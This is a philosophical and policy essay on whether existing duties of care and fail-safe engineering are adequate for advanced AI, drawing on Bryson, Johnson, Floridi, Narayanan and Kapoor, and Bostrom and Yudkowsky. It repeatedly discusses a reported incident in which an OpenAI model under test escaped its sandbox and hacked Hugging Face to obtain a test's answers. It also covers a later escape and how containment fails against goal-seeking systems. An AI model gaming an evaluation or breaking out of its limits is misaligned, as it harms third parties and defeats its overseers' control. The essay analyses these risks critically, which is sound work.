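# Are duty of care and fail-safe design adequate for advanced AI?

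## What does it mean to treat AI as an artefact?

An artefact is a thing that people make for a purpose, such as a bridge, a toaster or a computer program. When an artefact hurts somebody, lawyers and engineers ask established questions about how much care its maker took and how its design failed. The artefact view of artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI is only an artefact, so all duties and responsibility lie with the people who make, sell and use it. If this view is right, the same questions are adequate for AI, however capable it becomes. Critics answer that a system that pursues goals in situations nobody foresaw does not fit the assumptions behind those questions.

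When a steam boiler bursts, an investigator asks whether the safety valve opened, whether the operator had tied it shut to get more work out of the engine, and who built the boiler, but not what the boiler was trying to do.

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could find and exploit software flaws. The system under test escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the system took from 9 to 13 July. They believe the system inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's reference solutions and tried to obtain them instead of solving the challenge.

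California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Engadget, 2026) quotes his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. That environment was a sandbox, the safety device in this case. No court has yet tested his allegations. A public interest law group had already sued in September, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its argument, which sums up the artefact view: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

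But in this case people did ask what the system was trying to do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who helped to write the post-mortem noticed that the system had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* summarises OpenAI's technical report, which attributed the breach as much to a failure of alignment (getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what its makers intend) as to a failure of security. An inquiry into the valve alone would therefore cover about half of OpenAI's diagnosis.

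### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Philosophers and software engineers use the word "agent" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion in this debate. For philosophers, an agent is a being that can perform actions, and not everything a being does is an action. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives the example of John, who drinks milk because he believes it will quench his thirst. That is an action, and John's beliefs and desires explain it. If John blinks because sand got into his eye, a physical cause explains the blink, and he has not performed an action.

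A moral agent is a being that can reason about right and wrong, is expected to act accordingly, and can be held responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, but small children and animals are not, even though a child and a dog both act in the philosophers' sense. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, and others have duties towards it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives the example of simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices, and so are moral patients but not moral agents.

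An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The term comes from engineering and does not imply moral agency. "Autonomous" also has two meanings. A philosopher may use it for the kind of self-government that makes somebody responsible, while a robotics engineer means only that a machine, which can be as simple as a vacuum cleaner, runs to some degree without a person at the controls. "Advanced AI" means AI systems that work across many domains and act with substantial independence, including today's strongest models and their successors.

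Everyone accepts that people make AI. They disagree about whether an AI system could also be a moral agent or a moral patient and, if it is neither, whether treating it like other manufactured things is enough to keep people safe.

### How developers make a modern AI system

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but developers of modern AI mostly train it on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they build a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, in which each connection between units has a strength, or weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, so nobody writes this vast set of numbers by hand. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds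 of thousands of specialised chips. They refine the resulting model in post-training, where they may train it further on chosen examples of the work they want or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

Developers turn a model into an AI agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, and tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. A user then states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans, acts and plans again. People choose the data, the rewards, the tools and the limits, but usually not the individual steps. Developers also cannot simply read those steps from the model's weights in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood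 and that tests before release do not reliably predict risk in use.

### Three tools for dangerous artefacts

Societies have developed several ways to hold the makers of dangerous machines accountable and keep the machines under control, and three of these matter most for AI.

The duty of care is the obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Courts judge conduct against a standard of care, the level of precaution that separates careful from negligent behaviour. A finding of negligence depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable. California has sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, but its argument also relies on foreseeability. OpenAI wrote in August that capable AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as Engadget notes. Harm can be both foreseeable and undirected, because a company may foresee that a system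 will do something harmful without foreseeing or ordering the particular thing it does.

Fail-safe design brings a system into a harmless condition, called a safe state, when it fails or its operator loses control. For a train, the safe state is standing still. The designer has to know what the safe state is and provide a mechanism that reaches it even when nobody is watching. California's complaint describes an episode in which such a mechanism was apparently missing. IBTimes UK reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI system allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

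Engineers also have professional duties to the public, whatever their employer or client would prefer. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson gives an early example in an essay on steam engines and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt, who transformed the steam engine, refused to build high-pressure engines because he thought the risk of explosion unacceptable, and he held that engineers were personally culpable for accidents. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers, many of them poorly trained, built the engines anyway. A professional duty of this sort is weak when competitors reject it, because it binds only the people who accept it.

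### The EPSRC Principles of Robotics

The clearest statement of the artefact view comes from a meeting in Britain. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to discuss robots. The group drafted five principles, which appeared online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted them unchanged, in a semi-legal wording and a plainer one, with a commentary:

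1. Robots are "multi-use tools". Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. The commentary compares them with knives, which can spread butter or stab someone.
2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." People should design and operate robots, as far as practicable, to comply with existing law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
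3. "Robots are products." Their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security, as makers of household appliances and children's toys already do.
4. Robots are "manufactured artefacts". Designers should not use the illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out what it really is.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group had in mind something like the register of car keepers, and noted that a designer and a user might share the liability.

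Boden and colleagues wrote with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in mind. Under these laws, robots must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless that conflicts with the first law, and must protect their own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Boden and colleagues object that the laws are devices for telling stories, and question how a robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. Their most important objection is that the laws give orders to robots "as if they were people", when the people who design and use robots ought to be the subjects of any law.

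Bryson (2016), who helped draft the principles, explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the group meant each of the first three to correct one of Asimov's laws. A robot cannot commit a killing, so designers should not make it a tool for killing. Obedience would imply that the robot is a moral agent, so the second principle makes people responsible for keeping it within the law. And a robot has no self to protect, so the third principle is about protecting people from the robot. She concludes that a robot's maker should have the same responsibility for its working to specification as the maker of a car or a power tool, and that existing law should be adequate for both makers and consumers.

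In the Hugging Face case, the Principles' rule about finding the responsible party is easy to apply, since everybody knows whose system it was. That does not settle what the company owes, though. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic, a rival developer, that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The rule about safe products is harder to apply, because "working to specification" requires a specification, and developers train a model's behaviour without writing most of it down. The commentary on human responsibility describes robots as tools built to achieve "goals and desires that humans specify". OpenAI's staff specified a goal, but the harm lay in how the system pursued it, which they had not specified.

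Boden and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that robots may learn and adapt, and that users may make them do things their designers did not foresee, but that one or more human beings are still responsible. This rule for allocating responsibility is coherent, but it does not tell anyone how to keep an adaptive system from doing harm. The Principles leave that to safety standards that the robotics industry had yet to adopt or develop in 2010.

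According to Bryson, the research council feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to shift attention towards their safety. This motive may help to explain the Principles' confidence in existing law, though it does not make them wrong. Bryson also writes that the Principles are advice on good practice, not an attempt to determine what is possible. They are therefore poor evidence that no machine could ever be a moral agent or a moral patient. They are better read as a policy of treating robots as products and not building any robot that it would be wrong to treat that way.

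Brey uses the similar phrase "artifact ethics" more narrowly, for the study of the moral roles that individual artefacts play within or across larger networks of people and things. In his example, a speed bump is what he calls a moral factor because it slows cars down and so contributes to safe driving, though only people are responsible for it. Brey rejects moral agency for ordinary artefacts and doubts that even advanced machines would fully qualify. His position is therefore close to the artefact view, which is a claim about where duties and responsibility lie, but his term names a field of study.

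### What would count as adequate?

"Adequate" can mean several things, and people who argue about old tools and new machines often have different ones in mind. The yardstick adopted here consists of four tests, which come from no statute or professional code:

- Do the tools tell builders what to do?
- Do they prevent serious harm when people follow them?
- Do they identify who must answer for harm?
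- Do they repair the damage?

The history of boilers shows that guidance on safe design does not guarantee that accidents will be prevented. Engineers knew that they should fit safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, and they did, but the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because engineers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler and had designed for careful, competent operators, when the real ones had little training and good economic reasons to override the safety devices. The blame fell mostly on owners and operators and seldom on the engineer who had designed the engine.

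A law can also compensate victims without preventing further accidents. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people. Britain and the United States passed laws that compensated the families of passengers killed through neglect or default. These laws set no criteria for inspection and no qualifications for engineers, and they failed to reduce the number of explosions. The prospect of paying compensation, which in theory should make owners careful, was not enough, and accidents declined only after Congress passed a stricter law in 1852.

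The words "when people follow them" in the test of prevention matter for the OpenAI case. If California is right that OpenAI ran dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, OpenAI would have breached a sensible duty, which is little evidence about whether the duty is adequate. To show that the duty falls short, a critic needs a case in which the developer took every precaution that a reasonable standard could require and serious harm still followed. But this defence has a limit, because a tool that works only if operators behave as no real operators do, like the boiler-makers' valves, is partly at fault.

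We should also distinguish two criticisms of these tools. The first is that they need further development: better tests, clearer standards, stricter inspection, and more knowledge of how the systems work. The second is that they fail in principle, because they depend on something that advanced AI takes away and further work cannot restore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction when it asks whether autonomous robots require changes in our concepts or "just require technical adjustments".

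Evidence for the weaker claim is easy to find and is often mistaken for evidence of the stronger one. Steam had not outgrown the old duties in 1840, though an observer could have concluded that it had from the failed valves, the useless compensation laws and the engineers' ignorance of their own machines. Researchers studied the explosions, legislators and engineers set standards, and by 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people in Britain, against 383 in the United States, where enforcement lagged. So the fact that developers do not fully understand their models is not enough to show that the duties fail in principle. A critic who makes the stronger claim has to identify which assumption is missing and show that it cannot be recovered. It might be, for instance, that the maker can foresee the kind of harm, or that a safe state exists and the system will not work against being put into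 it.

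## Why do some philosophers and engineers say AI is only an artefact?

The leading defenders of the artefact view know that machines can learn and can surprise their makers, so pointing this out does not refute them. Their arguments are mostly about who should answer for what a machine does, and less about how to stop it doing harm. An argument that succeeds on one question can fail on the other.

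### Bryson's argument from design

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson starts from the fact that people make robots. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People have "perfect control over when and how a robot is created".
2. Whoever has that control over a thing is responsible for it.
3. To blame a robot for what its makers designed it to do would be to disown their responsibility for the design.
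4. So the responsibility stays with people.

Complex systems often have effects that nobody planned, and Bryson holds that designers still have a duty to look out for these effects and account for them. She also asks why robots should be different from young children, animals and machinery, which people already answer for despite controlling them imperfectly. If somebody's dog or car kills a child, for example, the owner is not guilty of murder but can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter.

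Taken literally, the claim of perfect control is false for AI that developers train, because they decide whether to train and release a model but don't decide everything it will do. Bryson considers this problem when she discusses neural networks and reinforcement learning. She replies that people understand the principles of optimisation well enough for "moral clarity", even if nobody knows what the individual parts of a network mean.

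Her reply is only half convincing. A developer can use the principles of optimisation to predict that a system rewarded for passing a test will tend towards whatever passes it, including shortcuts, but not to predict which shortcut it will find. The developer could therefore foresee cheating in general without foreseeing anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

But Bryson's argument does not require developers to have perfect control, as her own example of the dog shows. The owner is responsible for the bite because he chose to keep a dog and could have put it on a lead, even though he did not design its temperament or choose whom it would bite. So her argument can rest on a weaker premise, that anyone who chooses to create or keep something dangerous, and could have refrained, must take care that it does no harm. Modern training methods do not undermine this premise. If anything, a developer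 who cannot predict a model's behaviour has more reason to test it, restrain it or not release it.

The weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion, though. If I stab someone, the stabbing is my own act. If my dog bites someone, I have at most failed to control it, and I am negligent only if I was careless. Suppose a dog with no history of aggression jumps a fence that any sensible neighbour would have thought high enough, and bites a child. The child is hurt, but the owner may not have been careless. Philosophers call the equivalent case for machines a responsibility gap.

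The dog analogy is also less helpful as a guide to prevention. People have kept dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how high they can jump, but developers have no such experience with a model more capable than any before it. A dog is also an odd example to support the view that AI is only an artefact, because dogs have their own goals. The example does show that an owner can be responsible for something that pursues goals.

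Bryson has a further reason for not holding machines responsible, but it is less convincing today. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she treats freedom as something people attribute to a being when its behaviour is too complex for them to explain in any better way. On this account, a machine would act "of its own volition" only if its makers had obscured its decision-making so thoroughly that they could not predict its behaviour and had to teach it by punishment. She did not think machine learning obscured decisions to this degree. But today's developers come close to fitting her description, since they cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour in use and they shape it partly by penalising outputs they dislike.

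She can still reply that people should not build such machines, since her paper, like the EPSRC Principles, is mostly about what people should build. But she concedes that in the long term, treating machines as moral agents might be a simpler way to control a truly complex intelligence, and that the benefits might outweigh the loss of human responsibility.

Bryson and Kime (2011), in *Just an Artifact*, argue that the real dangers of AI are the same in kind as those of factories, advertising, weapons and political systems, namely that the people in control may misuse them through carelessness or malice. They think people fear power-hungry machines because the only intelligence people know is human, and it often comes with a desire for power. The chess computer Deep Blue could beat most human players, but its program contained no representation of human society.

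Bryson and Kime cite credit card fraud detection as an example of AI used responsibly. A program flags unusual spending and may block the card, but an employee phones the customer, and a person reviews the case before anything more serious happens, such as an arrest. An AI agent that takes thousands of steps between human checks lacks this protection. Bryson and Kime would presumably want it restored, since they recommend taking the same precautions, such as auditing, against a machine's flaws as against similar human errors.

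Bryson and Kime also discuss internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Some worms have disabled machines around the world by using up their processor time. To show that machines have no ambitions, Bryson and Kime remark that a worm no more intends to out-compete other programs than a bomb intends to destroy a city. But worms also show that software can spread and do damage without ambition, and without its programmer intending it. Somebody can therefore worry about systems that pursue goals without believing that machines crave power.

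### Johnson's argument from designers and users

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but not, on their own, moral agents. She objects to both sides framing the debate as if a computer must either be a moral agent or have nothing to do with morality.

Johnson takes five conditions for moral action from the philosophy of action. The agent must have mental states, including beliefs, desires and what she calls an "intending to act". It must do something outwardly, its internal states must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed by it. Johnson accepts that computers plausibly meet every condition except having mental states. For example, a signal from a computer can affect someone by switching off a life-support machine.

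To explain what computers lack, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. A gun is within reach, but only John picks it up and shoots her. Johnson thinks the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act, and that a computer has no such freedom.

One objection is that some learning systems are not deterministic either. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether a computer's indeterminism is like human freedom in the way that matters morally. But if nobody can know this, she is not entitled to conclude that computers can never be moral agents. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, complains that this use of autonomy depends on the dispute about free will, which philosophers would have to settle for humans before they could say anything about machines. Johnson admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious.

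The other half of her argument does not depend on free will. Designers set up an artefact to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users supply the inputs for purposes of their own. Whenever a computer does something, Johnson says, the intentions of the designer and the user are at work together with the way the designer has set the machine up to behave. She tests this on two cases:

- **A landmine** kills a child who steps on it many years after a battle. Nobody was controlling the mine, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. Their intentions still explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.
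- **A program** searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. It learns from each attempt, so that in time neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks that this changes nothing, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn". The designer and the user have simply taken a risk with something they do not fully understand, and they should be careful about what they release.

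In both cases, however, the people involved wanted roughly the kind of harm that followed. Landmines are for killing people, and the program's user wanted worms in other people's computers. The harder case is a system that does harm while working towards something harmless that its designer and user want, such as the solution to a test problem. Their purposes do not explain that harm in the way the soldiers' purposes explain the explosion. Johnson can still hold them responsible for taking a risk, but their responsibility then depends on how careful they were rather than on what they intended. Her argument therefore leads to the duty of care but leaves open what that duty requires.

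### Brey's argument from acting for reasons

Part of this dispute is about words, because some philosophers call even simple artefacts moral agents. The French sociologist Bruno Latour observed that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same speed limit, and he called them all "agents". In 2004, Johnson and Thomas Powers also called artefacts agents, but they placed the moral responsibility on the artefacts' designers.

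Brey judges concepts by their usefulness. A useful concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else that is important. Calling a speed bump an agent draws attention to the part that artefacts play in moral life, but it hides the difference between acting for reasons and merely causing something to happen. A speed bump causes cars to slow down, but the intention to slow them belongs entirely to the planners.

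The difference has practical consequences. If a person behaves badly, we can argue with them, appeal to their conscience or threaten them, but we can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. Unlike speed bumps, people also deserve praise and blame, or at least respond to them.

Brey's alternative is the moral factor, which is anything that helps determine a moral outcome or somebody's moral behaviour. A factor can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump and a pothole may both make drivers slow down, but only the speed bump is there for that purpose. Brey wants us to study whole networks of people and things. To judge whether a surveillance camera system protects privacy, for instance, an evaluator would look at the software, the operators, the rules they follow, and who can enter the monitor room. When something goes wrong, the evaluator can use the same analysis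 to divide responsibility among the people involved.

This is a sensible way to think about accidents, and it fits modern AI systems well because they combine a model with tools, permissions and human supervisors. But Brey's reasons for denying that artefacts are agents apply better to simple artefacts like speed bumps than to AI agents. Users can now instruct AI agents and change what they do by talking to them, so his contrast between talking to people and altering things no longer separates people from machines as clearly.

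Brey considers more advanced machines at the end of his paper. He grants that intelligent software has "intentional states of some sort" and that some future systems may be able to deliberate about right and wrong. People may also expect such systems to behave morally. He thinks this condition is easy to meet, but that responsibility is difficult because these systems lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. A system might be able to explain its moral reasoning and accept criticism of it, and Brey proposes calling such a system a "quasi-moral agent".

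His own test of usefulness counts against calling every machine a moral factor without distinguishing further, because the term covers both a pothole and a system that makes plans and revises them when it meets an obstacle. That difference matters to someone designing a barrier, whoever is to blame if the barrier fails.

### The argument about blame

Another argument for the artefact view is that companies and governments that use AI benefit if the public blames the machine when something goes wrong. The machine has no money to pay damages, and punishing it would not make its owner more careful. Talking about machines as agents makes it easier to shift blame onto them, so people should avoid doing so, even when the machines are very sophisticated.

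Bryson regards this as the main drawback of giving machines moral status. She worries that citizens might blame a robot for unnecessary deaths in a war when they ought to blame a politician. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, makes a related point about predictions of machines so autonomous that no human could be responsible for them. These predictions attract research money, and they can make people comfortable in advance with a future they could still refuse. According to *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, if companies release artificial agents for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, people will have chosen to trust particular learning algorithms and to do without the practices that assign responsibility to humans.

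The incentive is real, but Bryson's example is hypothetical, and experiments would have to test how far people excuse a company because they see its product as an agent. Calling a product only a tool can also shift blame, since a manufacturer who says this usually means that the user is at fault. Owners and operators took most of the blame for boiler explosions.

Engineers also cannot stop describing what a system was trying to do. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack refers to the goal its models were pursuing, and nobody could prevent a repeat without knowing that goal. The argument is a good reason not to treat a machine's goals as an excuse for its maker, but it is a poor reason to leave them out, and it is not evidence about what AI is.

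### Floridi and Sanders's case for artificial moral agents

The best-known opponents of all these arguments are the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) they argue that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. They ask for three things:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings act on each other.
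- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside.
- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A program may look adaptable to a user who sees only its behaviour, but entirely mechanical to a programmer who can read the code. In their sense, an agent that meets the criteria is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil.

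Floridi and Sanders can say this because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also has intentions and understands what it is doing. In their example, a search-and-rescue dog finds a missing person and is the source of something good, even though it is only playing a game and deserves no moral credit. In the same way, people could "censure" a harmful program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, without supposing that it feels guilty. They see an advantage in this separation, because investigators would no longer have to keep searching for a guilty human when there may not be one.

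Johnson answers that a level of abstraction that leaves out designers and users is the wrong one for deciding moral questions. Johnson and Miller (2008) develop this reply in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. According to Tollon, they point out that a traffic light and a traffic officer perform the same function but do not have the same moral standing, and they refuse to reduce morality to function. Brey objects that responsibility has always been central to the idea of a moral agent, so anything without it needs another name.

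In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) defend the designer's responsibility against Floridi and Sanders. They first argue that an agent that cannot modify the table of rules governing its behaviour is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They then argue that the designer would retain "strong moral responsibility" even in the case that should suit Floridi and Sanders best, where the agent could rewrite the whole table and met all the criteria.

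These replies succeed against the suggestion that investigators might stop looking for responsible people, but they are weaker against the rest of the theory. Floridi and Sanders do not say that a program deserves punishment, and what they call censure is what engineers do to any faulty machine. Their criteria are also useful for describing systems, because a safety engineer needs to know that a system that adapts may behave differently next month from how it behaved in testing. One can accept this description and still reject the label "moral agent".

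### "AI as Normal Technology"

The main policy version of the artefact view today comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades to spread because organisations are slow to change how they work. This argument has little to do with moral agency. Nor does it imply that AI will be unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

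Bryson argues that people are responsible for controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the bolder claim that people will be able to control it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on a distinction between capability and power. A system can be extremely capable and still have little power, because people decide what it has access to. They expect that people will require a system to be reliable in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. They do not rely on making the model itself safe, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims. Some of the protection therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters. They recommend controlling AI systems with familiar methods, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and strict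 limits on access.

They also doubt that anyone can forecast the risks of AI with much confidence, so they favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful models, because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

The Hugging Face attack poses a problem for the idea that systems will earn trust step by step. OpenAI's system escaped during a test, before anyone had decided to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a flawed sandbox is an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. But if a system can do serious harm while its developer is still testing whether it is safe, the tests need the kind of protection that they expect good test results to justify relaxing.

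Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and narrowed their position. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect superhuman AI much sooner than they do. The two groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that artificial general intelligence in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to happen, but their view that AI is normal depends on that forecast, which could be wrong. Bryson and Johnson instead rest their case on the fact that people make AI, which will be true however capable it becomes.

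The most direct published criticism is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to. They dispute the claim that AI will spread slowly, pointing out that many professionals began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. They also argue that AI could speed up AI research, which laboratories could automate without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt AI.

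Their most important objection is that control is not enough without alignment. Some of the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as limits on access, come from computer security, where designers already assume an intelligent opponent, but fail-safes and circuit breakers come from a different tradition. An electrical circuit does not look for a way round its breaker, so a century of success with circuit breakers is weak evidence that a similar device would contain a system that does.

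## Why might advanced AI be more than an artefact?

An engineer can predict how an electrical circuit and its breaker will behave because both are simple. Critics of the artefact view doubt that anyone can do this for advanced AI, and they conclude that the methods engineers use for reactors and toasters will not make it safe. Some critics also argue that an AI system might come to have interests of its own, so that people could wrong it. The two objections are independent, since an unpredictable system could feel nothing and a harmless one could suffer.

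### The argument from prediction

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper they drafted in 2011 and published in 2014, set out the best-known version of the argument about prediction. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They have no quarrel with the artefact view of simple machines. Designing a robot arm that avoids crushing people, they write, is no more morally difficult than designing a flame-retardant sofa. Their argument about more general systems runs roughly like this:

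1. Engineers make an ordinary machine safe by imagining what could happen inside it. The designers of a nuclear reactor think of valves failing, computers failing and the core heating up, and they arrange things so that none of these events becomes a catastrophe.
2. An ordinary machine has a purpose only in its designer's mind. Nothing inside a toaster represents toast, so if somebody puts a cloth in it, the toaster heats the cloth, which may catch fire.
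3. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, already departs from this pattern. Its programmers could not list a move for every position, because there are far too many positions. If they had somehow written down the move they thought best in each, Deep Blue would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions.
4. The programmers therefore gave up predicting its moves. What they could predict, with good reason, was that the moves would tend to lead to a won game.
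5. A general system would choose its actions in this way across thousands of settings, including some that no human being has met. People are the existing example. None of our ancestors had to cope with a vacuum, yet people have walked on the Moon.
6. No list of safe actions can cover such a system. Its makers have to define good behaviour by its consequences, for instance that what the system does will not harm people, and the system can satisfy that definition only if it works out the consequences of its own actions.

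Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw three conclusions about general AI:

- Its specific behaviour may be unpredictable, apart from being safe, "even if the programmers do everything right".
- To verify that it is safe, engineers must verify what it is trying to do, because they cannot check its behaviour in every setting.
- Ethical reasoning becomes part of what engineers have to build.

The most important step in the argument is that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue, which its programmers could not. A system that is better than its makers at a task must therefore be unpredictable to them, and better engineering would not change that. This makes the objection one of principle, whereas more research might answer the complaint that developers do not yet understand their models.

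Deep Blue was as unpredictable as the argument requires, but it never hurt anybody because it could only produce chess moves. The worst possible result was a lost game. The danger of unpredictability therefore depends on how much the unpredictable choices can affect. Chess also has an exact definition of winning, but nobody has an exact definition of harm, so a system can do damage on the way to exactly the result its makers defined, as OpenAI's did.

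### Certifying what nobody can fully predict

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who says, "I have no idea how this airplane I built will fly safely". He doesn't know whether it will flap its wings, but he assures everyone that the design is very safe. They think the makers of a general AI could offer only this kind of guarantee, and that the difficulty is telling a trustworthy one from wishful thinking.

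Regulators do not expect aircraft makers to predict everything. No one can say which gusts will strike an airliner over the next thirty years, so the maker shows that the structure can bear one and a half times the greatest load it should meet in service, and pilots keep within stated speeds and weights. Regulators also expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a test aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers estimate this rate by combining the failure rates of the parts with their knowledge of how the parts work together.

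Drug regulators manage with less knowledge of how a product works. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it relieves pain. They relied on experience of giving it to large numbers of people much like their next patients, and regulators today apply the same principle when they require trials before approving a new drug.

Society already accepts two substitutes for detailed prediction: a good understanding of the mechanism, and tests under conditions like those of later use. Neither is easy to provide for an AI agent. Developers understand the inner workings of their models poorly, so they can't reason from the parts to the whole as aircraft engineers do. Testing is difficult because showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of trials. A system that fails at a fraction *p* of its tasks has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent tasks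 without a failure. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this chance is about 5%, so a tester who sees 300 successes in a row can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million successes in a row.

Even that assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of what the system will later do. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates that testing for 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, because a narrower set might miss the kind of task the system fails at in use. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty without undermining the test. Drug trials also have to deal with variation, among patients, but an AI system, unlike a drug, can reason about the test it is in. OpenAI's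 system did so before it attacked Hugging Face.

Defenders of the artefact view can best reply that engineers can limit what a system is able to do without foreseeing what it will do. They can cut it off from the internet, let it read files but not change them, or require a person to approve every payment. These limits confine the system much as a chessboard confines a chess program. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they separate a system's capability from its power. The reply is sound, but the limits make an AI agent less useful, because people give it a browser and control of a computer so that it can do things nobody has listed. The limits also have to hold against a system that is searching for a way to reach its goal, and OpenAI's sandbox failed to hold against one.

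Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that specific behaviour is unpredictable stands, but it does not make a duty of care meaningless, since a developer may foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the act. They also claim that engineers must verify what a system is trying to do, but how far this is true depends on the system's access. The goal hardly matters if the system is confined to chess moves, but safety depends heavily on it if the system has wide access to other people's computers. Developers have no reliable way to read a goal from a model's weights, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky identify the need for verification without supplying a method.

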